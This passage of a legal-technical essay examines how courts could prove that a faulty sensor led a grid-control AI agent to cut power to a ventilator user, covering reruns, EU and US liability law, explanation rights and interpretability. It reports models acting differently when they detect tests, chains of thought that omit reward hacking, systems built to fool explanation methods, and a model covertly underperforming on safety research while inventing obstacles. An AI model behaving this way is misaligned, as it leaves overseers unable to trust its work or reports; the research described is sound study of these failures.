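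The order should also require the developer to disclose incidents involving its other customers. The operator knows only about its own grid, but if the same agent runs other grids, the developer may have reports of the same mistake from their operators.

### Rerunning the night

With these records, investigators can rerun the decision. They load the saved copy with that night's settings and give it the recorded inputs in their original order. Whenever the agent calls another program, they supply the reply that program gave that night. If the agent usually makes the same cuts, the reconstruction is probably sound. If it hardly ever does, something is missing, and the investigators should find it before they go on.

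They then correct the temperature reading, using neighbouring sensors to estimate the true value, and change nothing else. The log gives Mill's forecast load as the reason for the cut, but a separate program may have calculated that forecast from the faulty reading. Investigators who corrected the reading but kept the old forecast might wrongly conclude that the sensor hardly mattered. If the agent does something it did not do on the night, there are no recorded replies to that action, so a simulation of the grid has to supply them, and the two sides may end up arguing about the simulation.

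A single rerun proves little, because many AI systems choose partly at random among the outputs they rate as likely. The agent might cut off Mill in one run and not in the next. Investigators can try to repeat the exact run by using the original random seed, but this may fail because tiny rounding differences between computers can change a close choice. It is safer to repeat each version of the night hundreds of times and compare how often the agent cuts off Mill.

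Rerunning the wrong version can be worse than rerunning nothing. If the developer has since corrected the weakness, the current agent may never cut off Mill, and the test will seem to clear the old one. The operator can guard against this by recording the model's digital fingerprint when it installs it, a short code that anyone can recalculate from the file and that changes if the file does. If the agent keeps learning or storing notes as it works, the copy has to date from the night itself.

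An agent may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Investigators could find that rule in the software because engineers had written it, but a learning system can develop similar behaviour without anyone programming it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) found that advanced models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance. If the grid agent checks its sensors more carefully in what looks like a test, reruns will make it seem safer than it was. Investigators should make the rerun as much like live operation as they can, though the agent may still detect that the grid is simulated.

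The developer will often have to run these tests, since it has the hardware. Experts for both sides should agree on the method and the number of reruns before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, the developer could keep repeating the tests until it got a favorable result.

### What the reruns prove

Suppose the reruns go well for the family. With the recorded sensor reading, the agent cuts off Mill 940 times in 1,000, and with the corrected reading, it does so 30 times. (These figures are invented, like the others in the case.) The court wants to know how likely it is that the fault was necessary, meaning that the agent would have spared Mill without it:

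(0.94 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 0.97

In 1,000 nights like this one, the agent would cut off Mill 940 times. About 30 of those cuts would have happened even without the fault. The other 910 or so, 97 per cent of the total, would not have. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this percentage the probability of necessity.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The reruns must match the real night, so nothing unrecorded can have pushed the agent towards Mill. The corrected reading must be close to the true temperature, and correcting it must remove the effects of the fault and change nothing else. The formula also assumes that the faulty reading never saved Mill from a cut that the true reading would have caused. If it sometimes did, this doesn't weaken the family's case, because fewer than 30 of the 940 cuts would then have happened anyway and the true probability would be above 0.97.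 Chance matters less than these assumptions, because with 1,000 reruns of each kind it would rarely move either percentage by more than two points, and even then the answer would be above 0.94.

In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, the family only has to show that the fault was more likely than not a cause, which means a probability above one half. If p is the chance of the cut with the fault and q is the chance without it, then

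(p − q) / p > 1/2 exactly when p > 2q

In other words, the fault must have more than doubled the risk. If it exactly doubled the risk, half the cuts would have happened anyway, and the court could not tell whether this was one of them. An American federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. It required the families to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and they could not.

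The rule can be harsh. If the agent had also cut off Mill in 600 of the 1,000 reruns with the corrected reading, the fault would have raised the risk from 60 to 94 per cent. But the probability that the fault was necessary would be only 0.36, so the family would lose.

Some courts are reluctant to decide a case on statistics. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The Massachusetts court held that this was not enough for a jury to find the company liable, because favourable odds did not prove that the bus belonged to it. Reruns are better evidence because they test the agent involved on its inputs from the night of the incident.

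Even a probability of 0.97 covers only the link between the sensor and the power cut. Doctors would have to say whether the loss of power killed the man. Many home ventilators have batteries, and if his battery should have lasted longer than the 25-minute cut, its failure was also a cause. If the family blames the agent's design rather than the sensor, testing that claim would require another set of reruns with an agent that checks each reading against its neighbours.

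### What European law does when proof fails

If the developer refuses to hand over the saved copy, or hands over everything but the reruns are inconclusive, the family loses under the ordinary burden of proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) eases that burden for people who say a defective product injured them.

Under Article 9, which covers access to evidence, the family first has to present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The power cut, the death, the faulty sensor and the one-sentence log would probably be enough. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets and can require a party to present evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The developer can ask for evidence in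 return, such as data from the man's ventilator. Under the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling what it already has. The developer might therefore have to turn millions of log entries into a timeline, but it could not disclose an explanation it did not have.

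Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the family but lists conditions under which the court must presume what the family cannot prove. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the family suffered, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The court must also presume that the defect caused the harm if the family has established the defect and the harm is of a kind typical of it.

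These rules would give the family only limited help. If the developer withheld the model, the court would presume a defect but would not automatically presume that the defect had caused the death. Courts are supposed to decide what harm is typical mainly by looking at similar cases, and there may be none for a new technology. It is also not obvious that an agent has malfunctioned when it sheds load in an emergency, since the operator installed it to do that.

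Article 10(4) suits the grid case better. It applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely, the court must presume it. The preamble mentions a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. The defendant can dispute the difficulty and rebut any of the presumptions, for example with its own reruns.

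Much will depend on how judges interpret "likely", which the Directive does not define. The preamble contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. Suppose the evidence put the probability of causation at 0.6, another invented figure. A German judge, who normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, might find the link unproved but likely, and the presumption would then decide the case. In Ireland, where anything above one half is normally enough, the family would have proved the link without the presumption. There it helps claimants only if judges take "likely" to mean less than "more likely than not".

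The Directive also leaves gaps. A defendant cannot disclose a record it never kept. According to the preamble, the court should presume a defect if the law required a product to log its operation and the product had no means of doing so. But if no law required a log, a developer may be better off having recorded nothing. The operator holds the sensor readings, but it only used the agent, so it would not normally be a defendant under these rules. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

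A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence will appeal to companies whose systems nobody can explain. It should fail if ordinary testing would have exposed the problem. The grid agent's developer, for example, could have fed it false temperatures before selling it. Countries may restrict or exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws, notes that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

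### Which products, and in which countries

The Directive counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. People, but not companies, can claim for death, for physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and for damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. They cannot claim for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies these rules to AI agents and concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

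The new rules cover only products that come onto the EU market, or into service there, after 8 December 2026. If the grid agent went live in 2025, the 1985 product liability law would normally apply, even to a death in 2028. But under the new rules' preamble, a product counts as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, so a major update could bring the agent under the new rules.

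Countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it will apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the proposed starting date is 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

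If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person cannot normally enforce the Directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state. National laws may also differ. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold.

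### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product rules do little for a family whose best claim is that the operator neglected a sensor. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. If the family proved the neglect, the court might have been able to presume that the neglect influenced the agent's choice of Mill.

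The proposal never became law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the Commission's reason, "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025. Fault-based claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

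The argument has since revived, partly because AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI. But the parties are not completely united. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named the centre-right German member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

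Kokalari's reply does not address the family's problem. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but does not give an injured person a claim for compensation.

### The same claim in the United States

An American family would probably find it easier to get the records, but would have less help if the records were inconclusive. Federal rules let each side demand relevant documents and data, inspect and test what the other side holds, and question witnesses under oath before trial. The family could also subpoena the operator for the sensor readings, even if it was suing only the developer. A European family can sometimes get an American court to order a company in the United States to produce evidence for a case in Europe.

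Under the federal rule on lost data, if a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic data for a lawsuit and cannot replace them, the court can try to repair the damage to the other side's case. But it may presume that the data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them, so a developer that carelessly deleted the old model would escape this presumption. Under the European rules, a failure to disclose leads to a presumption of defect whatever the motive, although a developer that no longer has the file could argue that it has nothing to disclose.

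American law has no general rule that presumes a defect or a causal link because a technology is complex. Courts have made exceptions to the ordinary burden of proof where it seemed unfair. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not show which of them had hit his eye, and California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not done it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court called on the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. The grid family could cite both cases. But the staff in *Ybarra* had been awake and at least one of them probably knew something, whereas there may be nobody who knows why the agent chose Mill.

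### The argument over presumptions

A presumption can make a developer pay for a death that its product did not cause. The court will treat the agent as defective when it knows only that a defect was likely and that nobody disproved it. On this view, the outcome depends largely on which side loses when the facts are unknown. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, argues that product liability was already strict, with few defences, and easier proof makes it stricter still. Germany's chambers of commerce were uneasy about the disclosure rules, and DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) urged lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness.

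But the ordinary burden of proof also decides cases by ignorance, and it makes the family bear the loss. The better rule is the one that leads to fewer mistakes, which depends on how likely the link is. Suppose 100 families bring identical claims and a defect caused the death in 60 of them, but nobody can tell which (these figures are invented too). A court that demands near-certainty rejects all 100 claims and gets 60 wrong. If it presumes causation instead, it accepts all 100 and gets 40 wrong. Had the defect caused only 30 of the deaths, the presumption would produce 70 mistakes and the ordinary rule 30. The requirement in Article 10(4) that the defect or link be likely is therefore essential, and the objection would be a good one against any court that treated it as a formality.

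Supporters of presumptions also argue that if developers lose when the evidence is insufficient, they have a reason to collect and keep more of it before anyone sues. The developer is best able to do this because it can keep old versions, record seeds and test the agent with false readings, while the family can do none of these things. The preamble relies on a similar point, that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure.

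This argument is strong where records are missing, but weaker where a developer has kept everything and still cannot find out what happened. Often the developer will not need a full explanation, because reruns can show whether the reading mattered without showing how the agent used it. If reruns also fail, the threat of liability cannot produce the evidence. There are still reasons to make the developer pay, because it chose to sell a system it might be unable to account for and can insure against the cost more easily than the family can. But neither reason helps establish whether the sensor caused the power cut.

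The presumption also does not always burden the party with the best access to the evidence. Under the Directive, the developer could lose because the operator had thrown away the sensor readings. The developer can protect itself by requiring operators, as a condition of sale, to keep their inputs, which the next family could examine.

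## Asking for an explanation and testing whether it is true

Reruns can show that the faulty reading led to the power cut without showing how the agent came to choose Mill. The law gives some people a right to ask for reasons, but it mostly requires the answer to be clear, and a clear answer may be untrue. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the decision. A judge may not be able to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one that only sounds plausible.

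### What the law lets a person demand

Europe's leading case on the right to an explanation began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because the company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found that she could not afford it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

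An Austrian court found this answer inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the second court asked the EU's highest court what a company must disclose. An expert had advised the Austrian judges that CK needed her data, the formula, the value it gave each fact about her, and a year's worth of scores to check the answer against.

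The resulting judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), took a different approach. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because neither would be concise or intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, a company might say that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

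The words "actually applied" mean the explanation has to be true as well as clear. If the real assessment differed from the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent, the company also had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the details were a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this objection must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how much weight each fact carries.

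The family in the grid case probably could not use this right. It covers automated decisions about a person that use personal data, and the agent chose a district based on temperatures and loads. The GDPR also does not protect the data of people who have died.

The AI Act contains a separate right, whose current text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions a human made based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law provides no such right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only to people whom the GDPR does not help.

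In practice, nobody can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 86 covers only certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules that classify them do not apply until 2 December 2027. While the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's slides in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) described Article 86 as having no practical effect until those rules apply. Some systems may have longer, because the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, describes a grace period for types of system already on the market, as long as their design does not change significantly.

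Even after December 2027, Article 86 would not help the family, because it excludes AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure. These include systems that control the electricity supply, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU. The guide defends the exclusion by arguing that a grid-balancing decision has no individual legal effect on a named person. That fairly describes most power cuts, but a power cut that stops a ventilator does have such an effect on the person using it.

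### Letting judges decide what is adequate

The family would therefore have to seek an explanation in the lawsuit itself, and the judge would have to decide what kind of explanation was good enough. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, thinks judges are well placed to do this. By demanding explanations in case after case, they would build up a "common law of xAI" (explainable AI). This would give developers a reason to produce the kinds of explanation that courts had found useful.

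The explanation a court needs depends on the case. If an agency bans a chemical because an AI system predicted harm to human health, a court reviewing the ban may want to know what data the agency used, what type of model it chose and how often the model is wrong. A defendant with a high risk score is more likely to ask whether one fewer arrest would have lowered it. Deeks lists other questions for judges, such as who the explanation is for, how long it should take that person to understand it, and whether an independent expert should examine a secret algorithm under a confidentiality agreement. Deeks considers judges' lack of technical expertise an advantage because it pushes them towards practical answers.

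This flexibility is useful, since a statute passed in 2019 would probably have suited credit scores better than AI agents. But judges can only rule on the cases that reach them, and someone refused a €10 phone contract can rarely afford an expert. A judge can also find an explanation helpful and call it adequate when nobody has checked whether it is true. Deeks wants courts to use explanations to find errors and bias, which works only if the explanations are faithful. How to check faithfulness depends on the kind of explanation.

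### Ranking the inputs

A feature attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs that produced it. One widely used method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the output.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program forecasts a load of 50 MW for Mill in an average hour of the year. Adding the night's temperature reading alone raises the forecast to 58 MW, adding the time of day alone raises it to 54 MW, and adding both raises it to 70 MW. The temperature therefore adds 8 MW if it comes first and 16 MW if it comes second, and the time of day adds 4 MW or 12 MW:

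Temperature: (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 MW

Time of day: (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 MW

The explanation attributes 12 of the extra 20 MW, or 60 per cent, to the temperature. This would help the family, but it doesn't show how the program used the reading or whether the reading was accurate.

The answer also depends on the starting point. If the analyst starts from an average hour at that time of day, the forecast begins at 54 MW and the temperature accounts for the whole rise to 70 MW. Both calculations are correct, but the family would prefer the second and the company that made the sensor would prefer the first.

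### Finding the smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. This is the kind that the EU judges suggested for CK. In its usual form, it looks for the smallest such change. If x is the original input, f(x) is the decision, and d measures the distance between two inputs, the task is to find the x′ that

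minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Counterfactuals are easy to understand and fairly easy to check. If the developer says the agent would have spared Mill had the reading been 5 degrees warmer, an expert can put that reading into the saved copy and rerun the night.

The smallest change is harder to identify, because the inputs have different units. Suppose (again with invented figures) that Mill would have been spared by either a reading 5 degrees warmer or another 40 MW that Harbour could shed. One analyst divides each change by how much that input normally varies, which is 5 degrees for the temperature and 20 MW for Harbour. The distances are 1 and 2, so the explanation is the temperature. Another analyst divides the temperature change by the sensor's normal error of 1 degree instead. The temperature's distance is then 5, so the explanation becomes Harbour's lack of capacity.

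Counterfactual tests can also miss a cause. If the faulty reading and a badly set limit were each enough to make the agent cut off Mill, correcting only one would not change what the agent did. An expert who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

### Explanations that suit the party giving them

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that choices like these make such explanations unsuitable for legal disputes. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused someone a loan wants an explanation the customer cannot challenge. A complex decision has many possible explanations, so the bank can choose one that suits it without the customer being able to tell.

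An earlier paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), showed that a company could go further and build a system to deceive the explanation method. The researchers made a program that labelled criminal defendants high-risk because of their race. LIME, another attribution method, slightly alters a person's data many times and measures how the output changes. The altered records looked artificial, so the researchers added a detector that identified them and passed them to a harmless program, which used an irrelevant column of data. LIME then ranked that column as the most important factor, while the system still classified real defendants by race.

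Later work has mostly strengthened the case against attributions. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had seen explanation methods contradict each other in their work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for reasonably complex models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a changed input. The law has not settled which methods to use. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, which wrote a manual on Article 86 for an Austrian ministry, says that the article gives companies no detailed instructions.

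Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing can fix the problems with these explanations. An outsider can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and someone with enough access to do more would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. This is a good reason to prefer reruns to attributions. But a court, unlike a bank's customer, can have a neutral expert fix the method in advance, including the starting point and the measure of distance, as it can with reruns. Those choices would still be partly arbitrary, but the expert would make them instead of the developer.

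### What a model writes while it works

Many AI agents write out a chain of thought, which the developer may offer as the explanation. This text can show what information the agent noticed and which options it compared, and it sometimes contains an outright admission, but it can also leave out whatever determined the agent's choice.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In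 a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, so the research organisation METR repeated the experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the chain of thought nearly always showed that it had used the hint. A court could therefore give more weight to a chain of thought for a long calculation than to one for a quick choice between two districts.

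That distinction is becoming less useful, since models such as GPT-6 Astra can now solve hard mathematics problems without writing out any steps. Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by training it to look acceptable, because the model may learn to leave out the unacceptable parts and behave as before.

A model may recognise an experiment on its chain of thought as a test, just as it may recognise a rerun. In AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If such a model reasons more openly when it suspects a test, its chains of thought will look more faithful in experiments than they are in ordinary use.

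### Reading a model's internal activity

Investigators can also look for the cause inside the model. They search its activations for a pattern that goes with a particular idea, such as extreme cold, and then suppress or replace the pattern to see whether the output changes. They need to test the pattern this way because a model can represent an idea without using it in the decision.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how examining a model's internal activity can help test its explanations. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. When they had the model add 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the size of the answer while another worked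 out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was clear and mathematically correct, but it did not describe how the model had done the sum.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of what the model was doing. A judge who sees a convincing diagram therefore needs to know how many failed attempts came before it.

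Newer tools translate activations directly into ordinary language. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one model describes the activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. A close reconstruction shows that the words carried much of the information, but some details may still be wrong. Anthropic's December 2026 interpretability update reports good progress on this kind of translation and says the company already bases some of its working monitors on it. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

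For now, courts should treat these translations much as they treat an informant's tip. If a translation suggests that the grid agent had registered a conflict between Mill's temperature reading and the neighbouring ones, investigators know which readings to alter in the next rerun. The translation should not decide the case unless the reruns support it.

### When the developer cannot find the cause

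A developer with every record and full access to its own model may still fail to explain what the model did. OpenAI described such a failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. They compared its performance on matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in the capability version and about 10 per cent in the safety version, and did not disclose that its safety work was worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

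OpenAI's monitors missed most of this behaviour. The company found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It did not find the exact cause.

The comparison would still help a customer who had paid for safety research and sued over the quality of the work. It shows that presenting a task as safety research made the results worse, so the customer could prove that it got inferior work without proving why. But a claimant who had to prove that the model deliberately sabotaged the work would need more evidence, because a link between ethical doubts and worse results does not show that the doubts caused those results.

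When a developer says it does not know why its system acted as it did, the judge should ask what it did to find out. OpenAI could describe the comparisons it ran and when the gap appeared, but a developer that had never run a test could only say that its model was a black box.

### Testing the sentence in the grid log

The grid agent's log gives one reason for the choice, that Mill's forecast load exceeded a limit. If this explanation is faithful, it should predict what the agent does when the facts change. The agent should usually cut off Mill when the forecast is over the limit and spare it otherwise.

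Suppose an expert gives the saved copy 200 altered versions of the night. The expert varies the forecast, the temperature readings and the capacity of other districts separately, and puts the forecast over the limit in half of the cases. These are the results, all invented:

| | Agent cuts off Mill | Agent spares Mill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast over the limit | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Forecast within the limit | 16 | 84 | 100 |
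| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The reason stated in the log correctly predicts the agent's choice in 34 + 84 = 118 cases, or 59 per cent. But the agent spared Mill in 150 cases, so a person who always guessed "no cut" without seeing the log would be right 75 per cent of the time. The explanation fails because relying on it makes predictions worse. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two methods disagree only in the 100 cases where the forecast was over the limit, and the stated reason was right in 34 of those and wrong in 66.

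The sentence is partly true. The agent cut off Mill about twice as often when the forecast was over the limit, so the forecast had some influence, but the log listed it as the whole reason. If the log had listed the forecast as one factor among several, the comparison with "no cut" would be too strict, because a factor can influence a decision without being enough to predict a fairly rare event.

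The expert can then test other explanations. Suppose the agent tends to cut off Mill when Mill's temperature reading is much colder than the neighbouring ones, and this pattern predicts 181 of the 200 choices. The expert found the pattern by studying those cases, so it must be tested on new ones. If the agent again spares Mill in about 150 of 200 new cases, someone who always predicted that it would spare Mill would be right about 150 times. If the pattern correctly predicts 176, the family has a far better explanation than the one in the log.

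The developer could object that these tests show the agent's general behaviour, and that it may have followed the limit on the real night. The tests cannot rule this out. But the agent mostly ignores the rule described in the log, so the developer should have to produce some evidence that the agent followed it that night. The original reruns would help here, since correcting the sensor fault almost always spared Mill.

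The result also matters to the negligence claim. If the operator supervised the agent mainly by reading its log, it relied on reasons that did not match the agent's behaviour. The operator could have run the same 200 cases before letting the agent control the grid.

### Using only systems that people can understand

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks courts should not have to ask for explanations of opaque models and test whether they are true. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin would therefore use models whose workings people can read directly, at least wherever one performs as well as the opaque alternative.

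Rudin's best-known example is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On data from a Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system whose workings are secret. A defendant can see which rule applied and can argue that it is unfair to count age or sex at all.

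The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Deeks reports that they are often less accurate and that making an algorithm explainable can be expensive. Rudin considers this trade-off largely a myth for data that fit into a table with meaningful columns, such as age and previous arrests. The Florida example supports Rudin's view, and courts should be suspicious of a company that sells secret risk scores without having tried a simple rule first. The objection is much stronger for other work, because nobody has written a short list of rules that matches a large neural network at writing software, negotiating contracts or interpreting photographs.

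Grid control may lie between these cases. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies the opaque agent would fail to prevent two blackouts, and the best readable program would fail to prevent five (invented figures again). Three more regional blackouts could easily kill more people than the agent's unexplained choices do. A supporter of Rudin's position could answer that each person who loses power is entitled to a reason, whatever the average result. This argument is serious when a court sends somebody to prison, but weaker in an emergency where requiring a readable decision may lead to another person's death.

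The operator might be able to combine the two. The opaque agent could work out how much power to shed, while a short published rule chose the districts and protected streets where people depend on medical equipment. Bordt and colleagues likewise mention models that are "otherwise constrained" as an alternative to fully interpretable ones. A judge could read the published rule line by line to see why it chose Mill. But if the rule relied on the agent's load forecasts, a faulty sensor could still make it pick the wrong district, and the family would still need the reruns to prove it.

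## Using expert evidence that the judge cannot evaluate

An engineer will present the reruns to the court, and the judge will not be able to check the engineer's work. The family's engineer may testify that neighbouring sensors give a sound estimate of Mill's true temperature, and the developer's engineer may testify that they do not. The law gives judges several ways to use expert knowledge that they lack.

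### How courts borrow expertise

In American and English courts, each side usually hires its own experts and questions the other side's. The judge or jury then decides whom to believe. In English courts, experts owe their first duty to the court, not to the party paying them, and the judge can tell them to meet and write down what they agree on. The two engineers might agree that the sensor was faulty and that the reruns followed a proper method. The judge would then only have to decide how cold it really was in Mill.

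An American federal judge also decides whether a jury may hear an expert. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), an earlier stage of the Bendectin litigation, the Supreme Court told judges to check whether an expert's method was reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers, whether there were standards for using it, and whether the field accepted it. Testing matters because a scientific claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it is wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by falsifiability, and suspected that some other judges would be too.

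The test is now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. An expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, recalls in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh. Since 2023, the rule has therefore stated that the side calling the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The judge still does not decide whether the expert is right, so the family's engineer could pass the test and then fail to convince the jury.

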